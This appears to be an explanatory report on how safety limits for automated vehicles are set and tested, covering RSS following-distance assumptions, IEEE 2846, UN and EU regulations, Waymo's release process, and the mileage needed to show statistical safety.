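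For a standing pedestrian, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The pedestrian could then move 50 centimetres before stopping again, so a car has to be able to stop more than 50 centimetres from where the pedestrian is standing. If the pedestrian is waiting at a red light, they assume the car may expect that person to stay on the pavement and need not slow down in advance. If the pedestrian steps out anyway while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake.

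The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. A presentation by its working group, IEEE (2022), defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several driving situations, the standard lists the quantities for which a developer has to assume a limit:

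| Situation | Limits that the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Its hardest braking |
| Driving between two road users | For the one behind: its fastest acceleration, its weakest braking and its longest response time |
| Crossing a junction with a blocked view | For anyone who may be hidden: hardest braking, fastest acceleration forwards and sideways, and fastest change of direction |

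The standard leaves the values to the developer and sets no pass mark. One company could assume that front cars brake at 6 metres per second squared and another could assume 12, and both would have considered the listed quantity. According to IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and validate the values. A 2025 amendment to the standard adds lane changes and more types of road user.

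Regulators had set very few of these values by the start of 2022, and the working group found two. Germany lets designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre.

Choosing what speed to assume is harder for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. In the studies that the working group collected, pedestrians at junctions averaged 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, people crossing against the rules reached 4.6, and the fastest runner reached 12.4. If a person is 1.5 metres from the car's path and moves at 1.6 metres per second, they reach it in 0.9 seconds, so a car that responds in half a second has about 0.4 seconds to brake. At 4.6 metres per second, the person reaches the path in 0.3 seconds, before the car responds. A designer who considers that speed foreseeable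 has to make the car pass the van very slowly or leave more room beside it.

### Fitting the numbers to measured driving

One way to choose the limits is to measure what drivers do. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied IEEE 2846 to almost three hours of drone video showing 1,124 vehicles on a university campus in Aachen. They set each limit at the most extreme value in the data. In 328 cases of one car following another, the front car never braked harder than 2.01 metres per second squared.

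*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) compares that figure with others from the literature. The table shows the corrected formula's results for several candidate values of *B*, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second and the other assumptions unchanged.

| Front car's braking | Basis | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Hardest in three hours on a campus | 1.5 m |
| 3.0 | Drive on an inner-city ring road | 3.8 m |
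| 5.2 | Highest outlier in non-emergency driving | 27 m |
| 8 | German driving-school rule | 40 m |
| 10 | German regulation | 45 m |
| 12 | Capability of modern cars | 49 m |

A gap of 1.5 metres is too small for following another car at 72 km/h. The campus recording is too short to include an emergency stop, just as 5,000 passes of a parked van without a collision are too few to reveal a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. The maximum in a short recording is usually far below the most extreme value that drivers reach, so using it is less cautious than it looks. A longer recording would raise the maximum, and a designer who kept recording would end up near the physical limit and have to decide which events were too rare to include.

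*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) makes that decision explicit. It describes each kind of event by a few numbers, such as the front car's initial speed and average deceleration, and estimates a smooth probability distribution for them from driving data. A designer can then choose how rare an event may be and still count as foreseeable. The smoothing fills gaps between recorded events and extends a little beyond them, but it can also give some probability to impossible combinations. The method still provides little information about events far more extreme than any in the data.

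*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of surrounding traffic, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded driving rather than fixing them, because they vary with weather, road surface, vehicle and driving style. Fitting the limits to each scene makes the forecasts more realistic and less cautious. This suits ordinary traffic, but a braking limit fitted to calm driving will be too low when a driver makes an emergency stop.

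IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project in Arizona is using existing US recordings to define and validate values for a set of safety measures. RSS is one of the project's starting points.

### A careful driver as the yardstick

Regulators can also require the car to do at least as well as a careful human driver, instead of setting every limit separately. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), such a system has to avoid every reasonably preventable collision, and the regulation proposes simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver" to decide which collisions are preventable.

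The regulation's 2021 text, which Lexploria reproduces, also requires a minimum following gap of 1 second at 7.2 km/h, rising to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. With the response time, acceleration and front-car braking from the worked example, the 26.7-metre gap would satisfy RSS only if the following car could reliably brake at 4.4 m/s² or harder. Intel's library starts with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car in front. With those values, RSS would require 52 metres at the same speed.

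For a cut-in, when another car moves into the lane just ahead, the regulation describes two model drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how the simpler one works:

1. The other car may drift up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane without causing a reaction.
2. Once it drifts further, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking.
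3. The model driver then brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the present speeds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

These numbers determine which crashes a manufacturer has to prevent. If the other car is 5 metres per second slower, the model driver needs a gap of about 8.8 metres when the drift exceeds the limit. If it is 10 metres per second slower, the model driver needs about 21 metres. A collision after a cut-in with a smaller gap counts as unpreventable under this model. The regulation gives no source for the figures, although the Japanese car makers' association has published some background.

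The other model driver estimates whether the two paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared for a mild threat and 6 for an imminent one.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with a model's reaction. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

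| | Simple model | Path-predicting model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 cases | 10 of 38 cases |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The simple model didn't brake in four cases, none of which ended in a crash. It crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is the same however fast the cut-in is. A manufacturer could therefore meet the simple model's standard with a car that crashes where ordinary drivers don't. The path-predicting model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five cases, and once while the other car was still two lanes away. Its standard may require a car to prevent crashes that no attentive human could have avoided.

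The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since the sample contains only drivers who avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues consider this effect small, because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins they sampled from were crashes. Two thirds of the sampled drivers were under 35, so they probably weren't unusually careful.

Waymo built its own reference driver model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Its reaction time varies with how quickly events depart from what a driver would expect, a relationship Waymo fitted to human reactions in real crashes and near-crashes. The variable reaction time addresses the weakness that made the simple UN model crash.

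In 2022 Waymo reported tests on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, in which the simulated car had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move. NIEON, a model of a driver who is always attentive, prevented 62.5 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's driving software prevented 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. There were only 16 cases, so the software prevented just two more collisions than NIEON, and Waymo designed both the software and the benchmark. NIEON is still a demanding standard, because no real driver is attentive all the time.

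### What a longer distance does to traffic

If every car in a lane is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, the number of cars that can pass in an hour is

3,600 × speed / (distance + 5)

At 20 metres per second, a lane can carry about 4,000 cars an hour if they keep 13 metres apart, about 1,600 at 40 metres, and about 1,200 at 57 metres. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which at this speed is 36 metres and allows about 1,750 cars an hour. Compared with that, the RSS distance of 40 metres would reduce the lane's capacity by about a tenth.

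Intel's starting values are far stricter, giving safe distances of 66 metres for a self-driving car at this speed and 113 metres for a human driver, to whom Intel assigns a response time of 2 seconds. Intel warns that too wide a difference between the weakest and hardest braking would make it impossible to drive in dense traffic. At 50 km/h and with a response time of 2 seconds, the assumed acceleration doubles the safe distance from about 40 to 80 metres. Intel suggests assuming instead that cars don't accelerate past the speed limit.

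Long gaps also attract other cars. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of a 40-metre gap, about 17 metres remain between it and the self-driving car. The driver who cut in is at fault under RSS, but the self-driving car still has to brake to restore its distance. If it drives 1 metre per second slower than the new car, it needs about 23 seconds to reopen the gap, and another car may move in before then. Each cut-in leaves the self-driving car less room than the rule requires, so a longer distance can lead to more of the situations it was meant to prevent. A shorter distance leaves less room if the front car brakes hard. The formula doesn't include data on how often drivers cut in at each distance, which is needed to compare the two effects.

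Intel chose the numbers behind its sideways safe distance so that cars in neighbouring lanes could pass each other. A 2-metre-wide car centred in a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side, so it can drift no further than that while it responds and then corrects. Intel therefore assumed that a car accelerates sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared for 2 seconds and then corrects at 0.8 metres per second squared, which gives a total drift of exactly half a metre. It added 10 centimetres for small fluctuations, a value it called "desirably small".

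Certad and colleagues measured sideways accelerations of up to 1.18 metres per second squared in cars passing each other on the campus, six times Intel's limit. Such a peak may last only an instant, so it doesn't necessarily move a car out of its lane. But the comparison shows that Intel's limit reflects the width of a lane more than how people drive. *SafeCast* allows 1 metre for sideways fluctuations on motorways, ten times Intel's allowance.

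### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

Koopman and colleagues accept the physics of RSS but doubt that a car can determine the numbers it needs. Koopman's coauthor Weast worked for Intel, which also funded the research, so these objections come partly from within the project.

Friction has the largest effect. If the rear car in the worked example is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared while the front car is on dry road, the safe distance rises from 40 to 206 metres. Koopman and colleagues calculate more than half a kilometre for a similar case at 25 metres per second. Friction can differ between two cars on the same road, for example when one has its wheels in cleared tracks in the snow and the other is slightly to the side.

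Both cars brake less strongly downhill. If the slope reduces each car's deceleration by 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance in the example rises to about 55 metres. Bends also weaken braking, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car.

The rear car can't inspect the front car's brakes and tyres, which owners sometimes upgrade. The rear car's own brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. A front car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

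Assuming the worst value for everything would solve most of these problems, but the car would then need a gap of hundreds of metres on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. One set might cover flat, dry motorway at close to 55 mph, and another any hill with patches of ice. Each set has its own limits on braking, so a designer can prove that the car's following distance is safe within those limits.

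The car then has to choose the right set. It can use early evidence of danger, for example by switching to the limits for ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. On a street with parked cars, it would assume little risk from children in the middle of the night, more if children are nearby, and a great deal if a ball rolls into the road. Designers could begin with a car that drives below 20 km/h in most conditions, then add sets that allow higher speeds as they validate them.

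Koopman and colleagues concede that this can look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another. The proof applies only if the car has chosen the right set of limits, so a car that mistakes black ice for a wet road follows far too closely. The approach does make the question clearer for testers, who can measure how often the car chooses limits that don't match the road. It also allows short following distances on good roads without applying them everywhere.

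### Adding sensor error to the distance

RSS treats the measured distance and speeds as exact. A designer can allow for errors by working out how much each one changes the required distance and adding a reserve to that distance. The errors in this table are invented, and each is one standard deviation.

| Measurement | Error | Effect on the required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the front car | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
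| Front car's speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.25 m |
| Own speed | 0.1 m/s | 0.6 m |

In the worked example, an error of 1 metre per second in the front car's speed changes the safe distance by 2.5 metres, and the same error in the self-driving car's own speed changes it by almost 6. If the errors are independent, the square root of the sum of their squared effects gives a combined standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. To limit the chance of too small a reserve to 1 in 100,000, the designer again needs 4.26 standard deviations, which here is 6.2 metres. The measured gap therefore has to be about 47 metres for the designer to be confident that the car has the 40 it needs.

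Suppose each reading has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that leaves the car too close. At ten readings a second with independent errors, a car that always kept to the minimum distance would be too close about once every three hours. This can cause harm only if the car in front brakes as hard as it can at that moment, so the designer is also relying on hard braking being rare.

Koopman and colleagues oppose putting probability distributions into the formula because the result would no longer be a proof of safety. They also point out that a run of badly wrong readings is always possible, and that a car has to react before it can collect enough readings to rule one out. A reserve of 6 metres also doesn't help when the sensors miss the front car altogether, because the car then has no measured gap to add it to.

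## How much risk may remain, and who decides?

The 1 in 100,000 chance of error in the last calculation and the cap of 5 in 100,000 on collisions beside the parked van were both assumptions. For a real car, somebody has to decide how much danger may remain once all the protective measures are in place. Engineers call this residual risk, and they call the condition it must meet to be tolerable an acceptance criterion. Companies and regulators use several kinds of criterion, and a car can satisfy one while failing another.

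### Rates, comparisons and reasonable effort

The simplest criterion is a fixed rate. Certification guidance for airliners allows any one kind of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft, about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. They also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, which helps when an engineer has underestimated a probability.

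A footnote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* suggests an "indicative" rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation for driverless vehicles, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

A death rate is an average, so ten crashes that kill one person each count the same as one crash that kills ten. Britain's Health and Safety Executive judges large accidents separately. It considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, even if the risk to each individual is low.

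Regulators can also require the car to be no worse than human drivers, but how strict that is depends on which drivers they mean. Roughly 30 per cent of US road deaths involve a drunk driver, so the average includes a lot of driving that nobody would accept from a machine. A "competent and careful" driver is a stricter standard, but nobody collects accident statistics for such drivers, so the UN and Waymo have had to model them as reference drivers. If the comparison covers only total harm, a car that greatly reduces ordinary crashes can pass even if it introduces a new kind of disaster that human drivers hardly ever cause.

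British health and safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. An employer must adopt a protective measure unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Slowing from high to medium speed beside the van adds 3 seconds and prevents an average of 1.9 units of harm, so the plain average favours high speed. But the delay is only 1.6 times the harm prevented, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the car would have to slow down. Slowing further, from medium to low speed, adds 7 seconds and prevents 0.1 units of harm. That delay is 70 times the harm prevented, so the car could stay at medium speed.

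The law sets no fixed ratio, and the result still depends on the estimated probabilities. If the estimates are ten times too low, the first ratio appears to be 16 instead of 1.6, and a manufacturer could argue that slowing down is unreasonable. However, a system that meets the criterion this year may not meet it later, because a measure that is now too expensive can become compulsory when a cheaper sensor comes out.

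Car makers and regulators now most often use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on dangerous malfunctions, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. This definition is broad enough to cover rare disasters, but engineers need another criterion to decide whether a risk of 1 in a million is acceptable. The EU regulation calls risk unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

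### The rates in one unit

The table converts these rates into deaths per billion hours of vehicle operation. It assumes that road vehicles average 30 mph (48 km/h) and that an airliner carries 150 people, all of whom die in a catastrophic failure.

| Criterion or record | Original figure | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicative rate | 1 death per 10 million hours | 100 |
| US roads, 2024 | about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles | 360 |
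| US roads, leaving out deaths that involve a drunk driver | about 0.84 per 100 million miles | 250 |
| Airliner, one kind of catastrophic failure | 1 per billion hours | 150 |
| Airliner, all 100 kinds together | 1 per 10 million hours | 15,000 |

The limit of one failure per billion hours is a hundred times lower than the EU's rate for cars, but it applies separately to each of about 100 kinds of failure. Together, an airliner's systems may therefore destroy the aircraft as often as the EU rate allows a driverless vehicle to kill one person. For someone on board, that is 100 deaths per billion hours of flying, the same number as in the first row.

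The EU rate is a little over a quarter of the US road death rate. European roads are safer than American ones, so the rate is less demanding in Europe than this comparison suggests. It also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre, because it is set per hour. A vehicle that averages 100 km/h is allowed one death per billion kilometres, while a shuttle that averages 30 km/h is allowed 3.3.

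The street in the van example is far too dangerous by this standard. Suppose a car passes ten such vans an hour at medium speed and one collision in ten is fatal. With a collision probability of 2 in 100,000 per pass, the car would cause 20,000 deaths per billion hours, 200 times the EU rate. To meet that rate, the probability would have to be below 1 in 10 million per pass, even if parked vans were the only danger on the road.

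A rate doesn't limit the total number of deaths. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which is 110 billion hours at 30 mph, so the EU rate would allow about 11,000 deaths a year if driverless vehicles did all of that driving. EU law has so far limited the total by allowing at most 1,500 registrations a year of each driverless vehicle type. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, the rate would allow about one death every two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting the registration limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

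### What the EU requires beside a parked van

The 2022 regulation also sets numerical requirements for particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car that approaches the van at 50 km/h could therefore hit a child at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement.

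The regulation's general duties may demand more. The car must avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions and anticipate danger from pedestrians it can't see, and a child behind a parked van is easy to foresee. Testers can measure on a track whether the car slowed by 20 km/h, but somebody has to judge whether it anticipated the danger well enough. The European Commission sets stricter rules for cars that park themselves. They may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass mark for the tests.

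Two other provisions in the European Commission's 2022 regulation limit how designers may weigh harm to different people. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the software may not weight people by their personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. A planner that assigned a larger penalty to a passenger's death than to a pedestrian's would break the second rule.

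The manufacturer writes its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The approval authority examines the documents and does spot checks and tests. If the authority is satisfied, the residual risk counts as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety afterwards.

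### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel texts with different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether to turn it into law.

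Both texts require the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Sandhu and colleagues list the main ways in which a manufacturer has to show this:

- It must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to operation, and have it audited.
- It must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
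- After the car goes on sale, it must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

The texts also assume that the software won't change how it drives by learning on the road, so the car an authority assesses should behave like the one a customer gets.

The January draft of the global technical regulation sets no tolerable rate of deaths or injuries, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds no quantitative performance requirements in it. The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system should aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Taken literally, the first requirement allows no collisions, and no manufacturer could prove in advance that its system would meet it. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)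 show that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

Manufacturers therefore largely decide how careful the "competent and careful" driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept, with no approach presumed better than another. One company could use a model driver with a fixed reaction time, and another could rely on observed driving behaviour. Another drafting proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would count problems that appear after deployment as an unreasonable risk to safety only if an analysis of their frequency and severity shows that they present an unreasonable risk. This test is circular, and a manufacturer would still have to decide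 how to compare a frequent scrape with a rare death. The guidance is still a draft and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest.

There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit on risk. A manufacturer can prepare for a fixed set of tests, but in a safety case it must explain how it looked for dangers that nobody had listed. A single death rate would also be hard to apply to both a slow shuttle and a motorway truck. Without a number, however, two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. Since countries recognise each other's approvals, a car approved by the most lenient authority can be sold in the other countries too.

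Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation has no comparable date. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a vote formally establishes such a regulation, and each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that China plans a national rule based on the same text, with more detailed provisions.

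### The United States

The United States has no federal safety rule written for automated driving, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case fits poorly into that system because someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

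NHTSA is working on a different kind of standard. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure each one. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles meet the requirements. The agency plans to ask for public comment first and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Tests like these suit common situations, such as stopping for a school bus, but they can cover a rare danger only if the people who write them have thought of it.

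NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance for manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it began a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026 on possible chapters, including safety cases and safety management systems. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand the agency's authority and replace the current mix of state rules. For now, companies decide whether their software is safe enough, subject to state rules, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong.

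### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, makes this decision. Waymo assesses each new release against twelve criteria. Some of them measure driving, including how often the car stops or gets stranded without good reason, so a release can't score well simply by being timid. Others check whether engineers have completed a process, such as dealing with known bugs. Five of the twelve bear most directly on rare, severe harm:

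| Criterion | How it deals with severe harm |
|---|---|
| System safety | Rates each possible cause of harm by its probability and the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Collision avoidance testing | Compares the car with a reference driver when other road users create a conflict, counting likely injuries as well as collisions |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with human driving |
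| High severity assessment | Lists foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury, tracks how often new ones turn up, and tests the car in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Assesses each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do |

Judging each collision by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused avoids treating all collisions alike. If a bug makes the car clip a traffic cone in a test, engineers can ask what would have happened if a person had been standing there. Separating collision rates by severity also prevents a fall in scraped bumpers from hiding a rise in serious injuries, although the rate for the most severe level is based on the fewest real crashes.

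The rate at which testers find new dangerous scenarios helps indicate how many are still unknown. If they found 20 in the first million miles and only one in the latest million, they have probably seen most of the situations that occur every million miles or so, but have learned little about those that occur once in 100 million miles. Waymo also prioritises improvements in these scenarios by frequency, so the rarest are likely to come last. Favarò and colleagues give the cut-off only as "X%".

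At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets and makes the final decision on the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them for a release the company is eager to launch.

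Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to combine risks from such different sources into one number, so the board weighs Waymo's twelve results qualitatively. No criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Good results on ordinary collisions could therefore make up for a poor result on severe ones, which a strict limit on severe harm would rule out.

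The board also decides how the release goes into service. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the car handles each one. These restrictions act as a safety margin against mistakes in the approval. Suppose Waymo expected a release to cause one serious injury per 100 million miles, but the true rate was ten times higher. With a cap of 5 million miles, the expected number of serious injuries would still be 0.5.

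Releasing software in stages is particularly useful against faults that a whole fleet shares. In an earlier example, one software release in 100 had a fault that caused about 100 collisions in 10,000 passes of a parked van. A company that monitored the first 500 passes and then withdrew the release would have about five collisions instead of 100. But neither stages nor a mileage cap reduces the risk per mile, so a pedestrian who meets one of the first cars is no safer.

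Waymo hasn't published its targets for the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of evidence the company considers but not how much risk it accepts. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the engineers whose methods it examines, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

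The approval process has let some foreseeable problems through. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Construction zones and school buses are common in American traffic, so the people who approved the service either missed or underrated these problems. Waymo's twelfth criterion, which covers monitoring in the field, provides for suspending part of the service when such a problem appears.

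### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who helped correct the RSS formula, and the law professor William Widen argue that autonomous cars wouldn't be acceptably safe just because they killed fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

One of their objections is that the cars may shift risk onto vulnerable people. This table's figures for automated cars are invented, while those for human drivers roughly match US data.

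| Deaths per 10 billion miles | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 95 | 50 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

If autonomous cars cut total deaths by a quarter but raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by 60 per cent, their risk would not count as unreasonable under the EU's definition, which compares overall risk. The cars might still break the EU's rule against putting passengers first, if their designers had accepted the extra pedestrian deaths to protect passengers.

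Koopman and Widen also object that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and kills somebody can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen argue that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for any breach. US recall rules already apply a similar principle by requiring a manufacturer to fix a dangerous defect even if its cars are safer than average.

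Their third concern is fairness. A car's software may recognise some people, such as wheelchair users or people with dark skin at night, less reliably than others. A company may also test its least mature software in neighbourhoods whose residents have little influence. How Waymo divides its mileage among cities also affects who bears the risk, although Favarò and colleagues write that the company doesn't intend to disfavour any location.

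A regulator could meet these objections by limiting the risk to each group as well as the average risk, for example by requiring that no group face more risk from autonomous cars than from human drivers. Checking such limits takes much more data. Pedestrians and cyclists account for about a fifth of US road deaths, so measuring their death rate as precisely as the overall rate takes about five times as many miles. There might never be enough data for wheelchair users, in which case a regulator would have to rely on tests of whether the car detects them.

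The main argument against demanding safer automated cars before introducing them is that more people would die during the wait. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, each year of delay would lead to about 390 more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared introducing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled many different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every case. In some cases, the difference was more than half a million lives.

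That result assumes that the cars are 10 per cent safer when they arrive. If they are 10 per cent more dangerous, the same tenth of US driving would cause about 390 extra deaths a year. The result also assumes that the public will let the programme continue after a shocking crash. A severe failure can delay the benefits that early deployment was supposed to bring. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

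If a company's cars are safer overall but more dangerous to pedestrians, it can often avoid the conflict by making them drive more slowly where people walk, though journeys will take longer. It can't avoid the conflict when it needs another year to fix the problem. With the numbers in the table, keeping the cars off the road would lead to 45 more deaths inside vehicles and 15 fewer outside them for every 10 billion miles. Someone who counts every death equally would let the cars drive, but someone who thinks pedestrians have a stronger claim to protection, because they never agreed to the risk, might not. Better crash data wouldn't settle that disagreement.

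## How can protection against rare events be tested before deployment?

A limit such as the EU's indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours is useful before a car enters service only if someone can show that the car meets it. The most direct way is to drive the car and count the failures, but rarer failures take more driving to measure. Researchers have several ways to reduce the driving, but each relies on an assumption that is hardest to check for the rarest events.

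### Miles without a death

If a car passes a parked van 5,000 times without a collision, we can rule out collision rates above about 3 in 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The same reasoning applies to miles driven. At a death rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so *n* miles without a death give a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/*n* on the death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph. By the same rule, showing that a system meets the EU's rate would take 30 million hours without a death.

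Cars that are safer than human drivers would often fail this test. If their true death rate is half that of human drivers, they have a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Even cars ten times safer than human drivers would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive if some failures occur. All the figures in the table are in miles, at 95 per cent confidence.

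| What the testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

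Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes so long because it requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. If a fleet is truly 20 per cent safer, the chance of showing that it is better is 80 per cent after 11 billion miles and 50 per cent after 5 billion. If it is only 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance requires 215 billion miles.

Testing can feasibly measure a car's crash rate, but its death rate can't be inferred from that. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, while an autonomous car that avoids most minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian could have far fewer.

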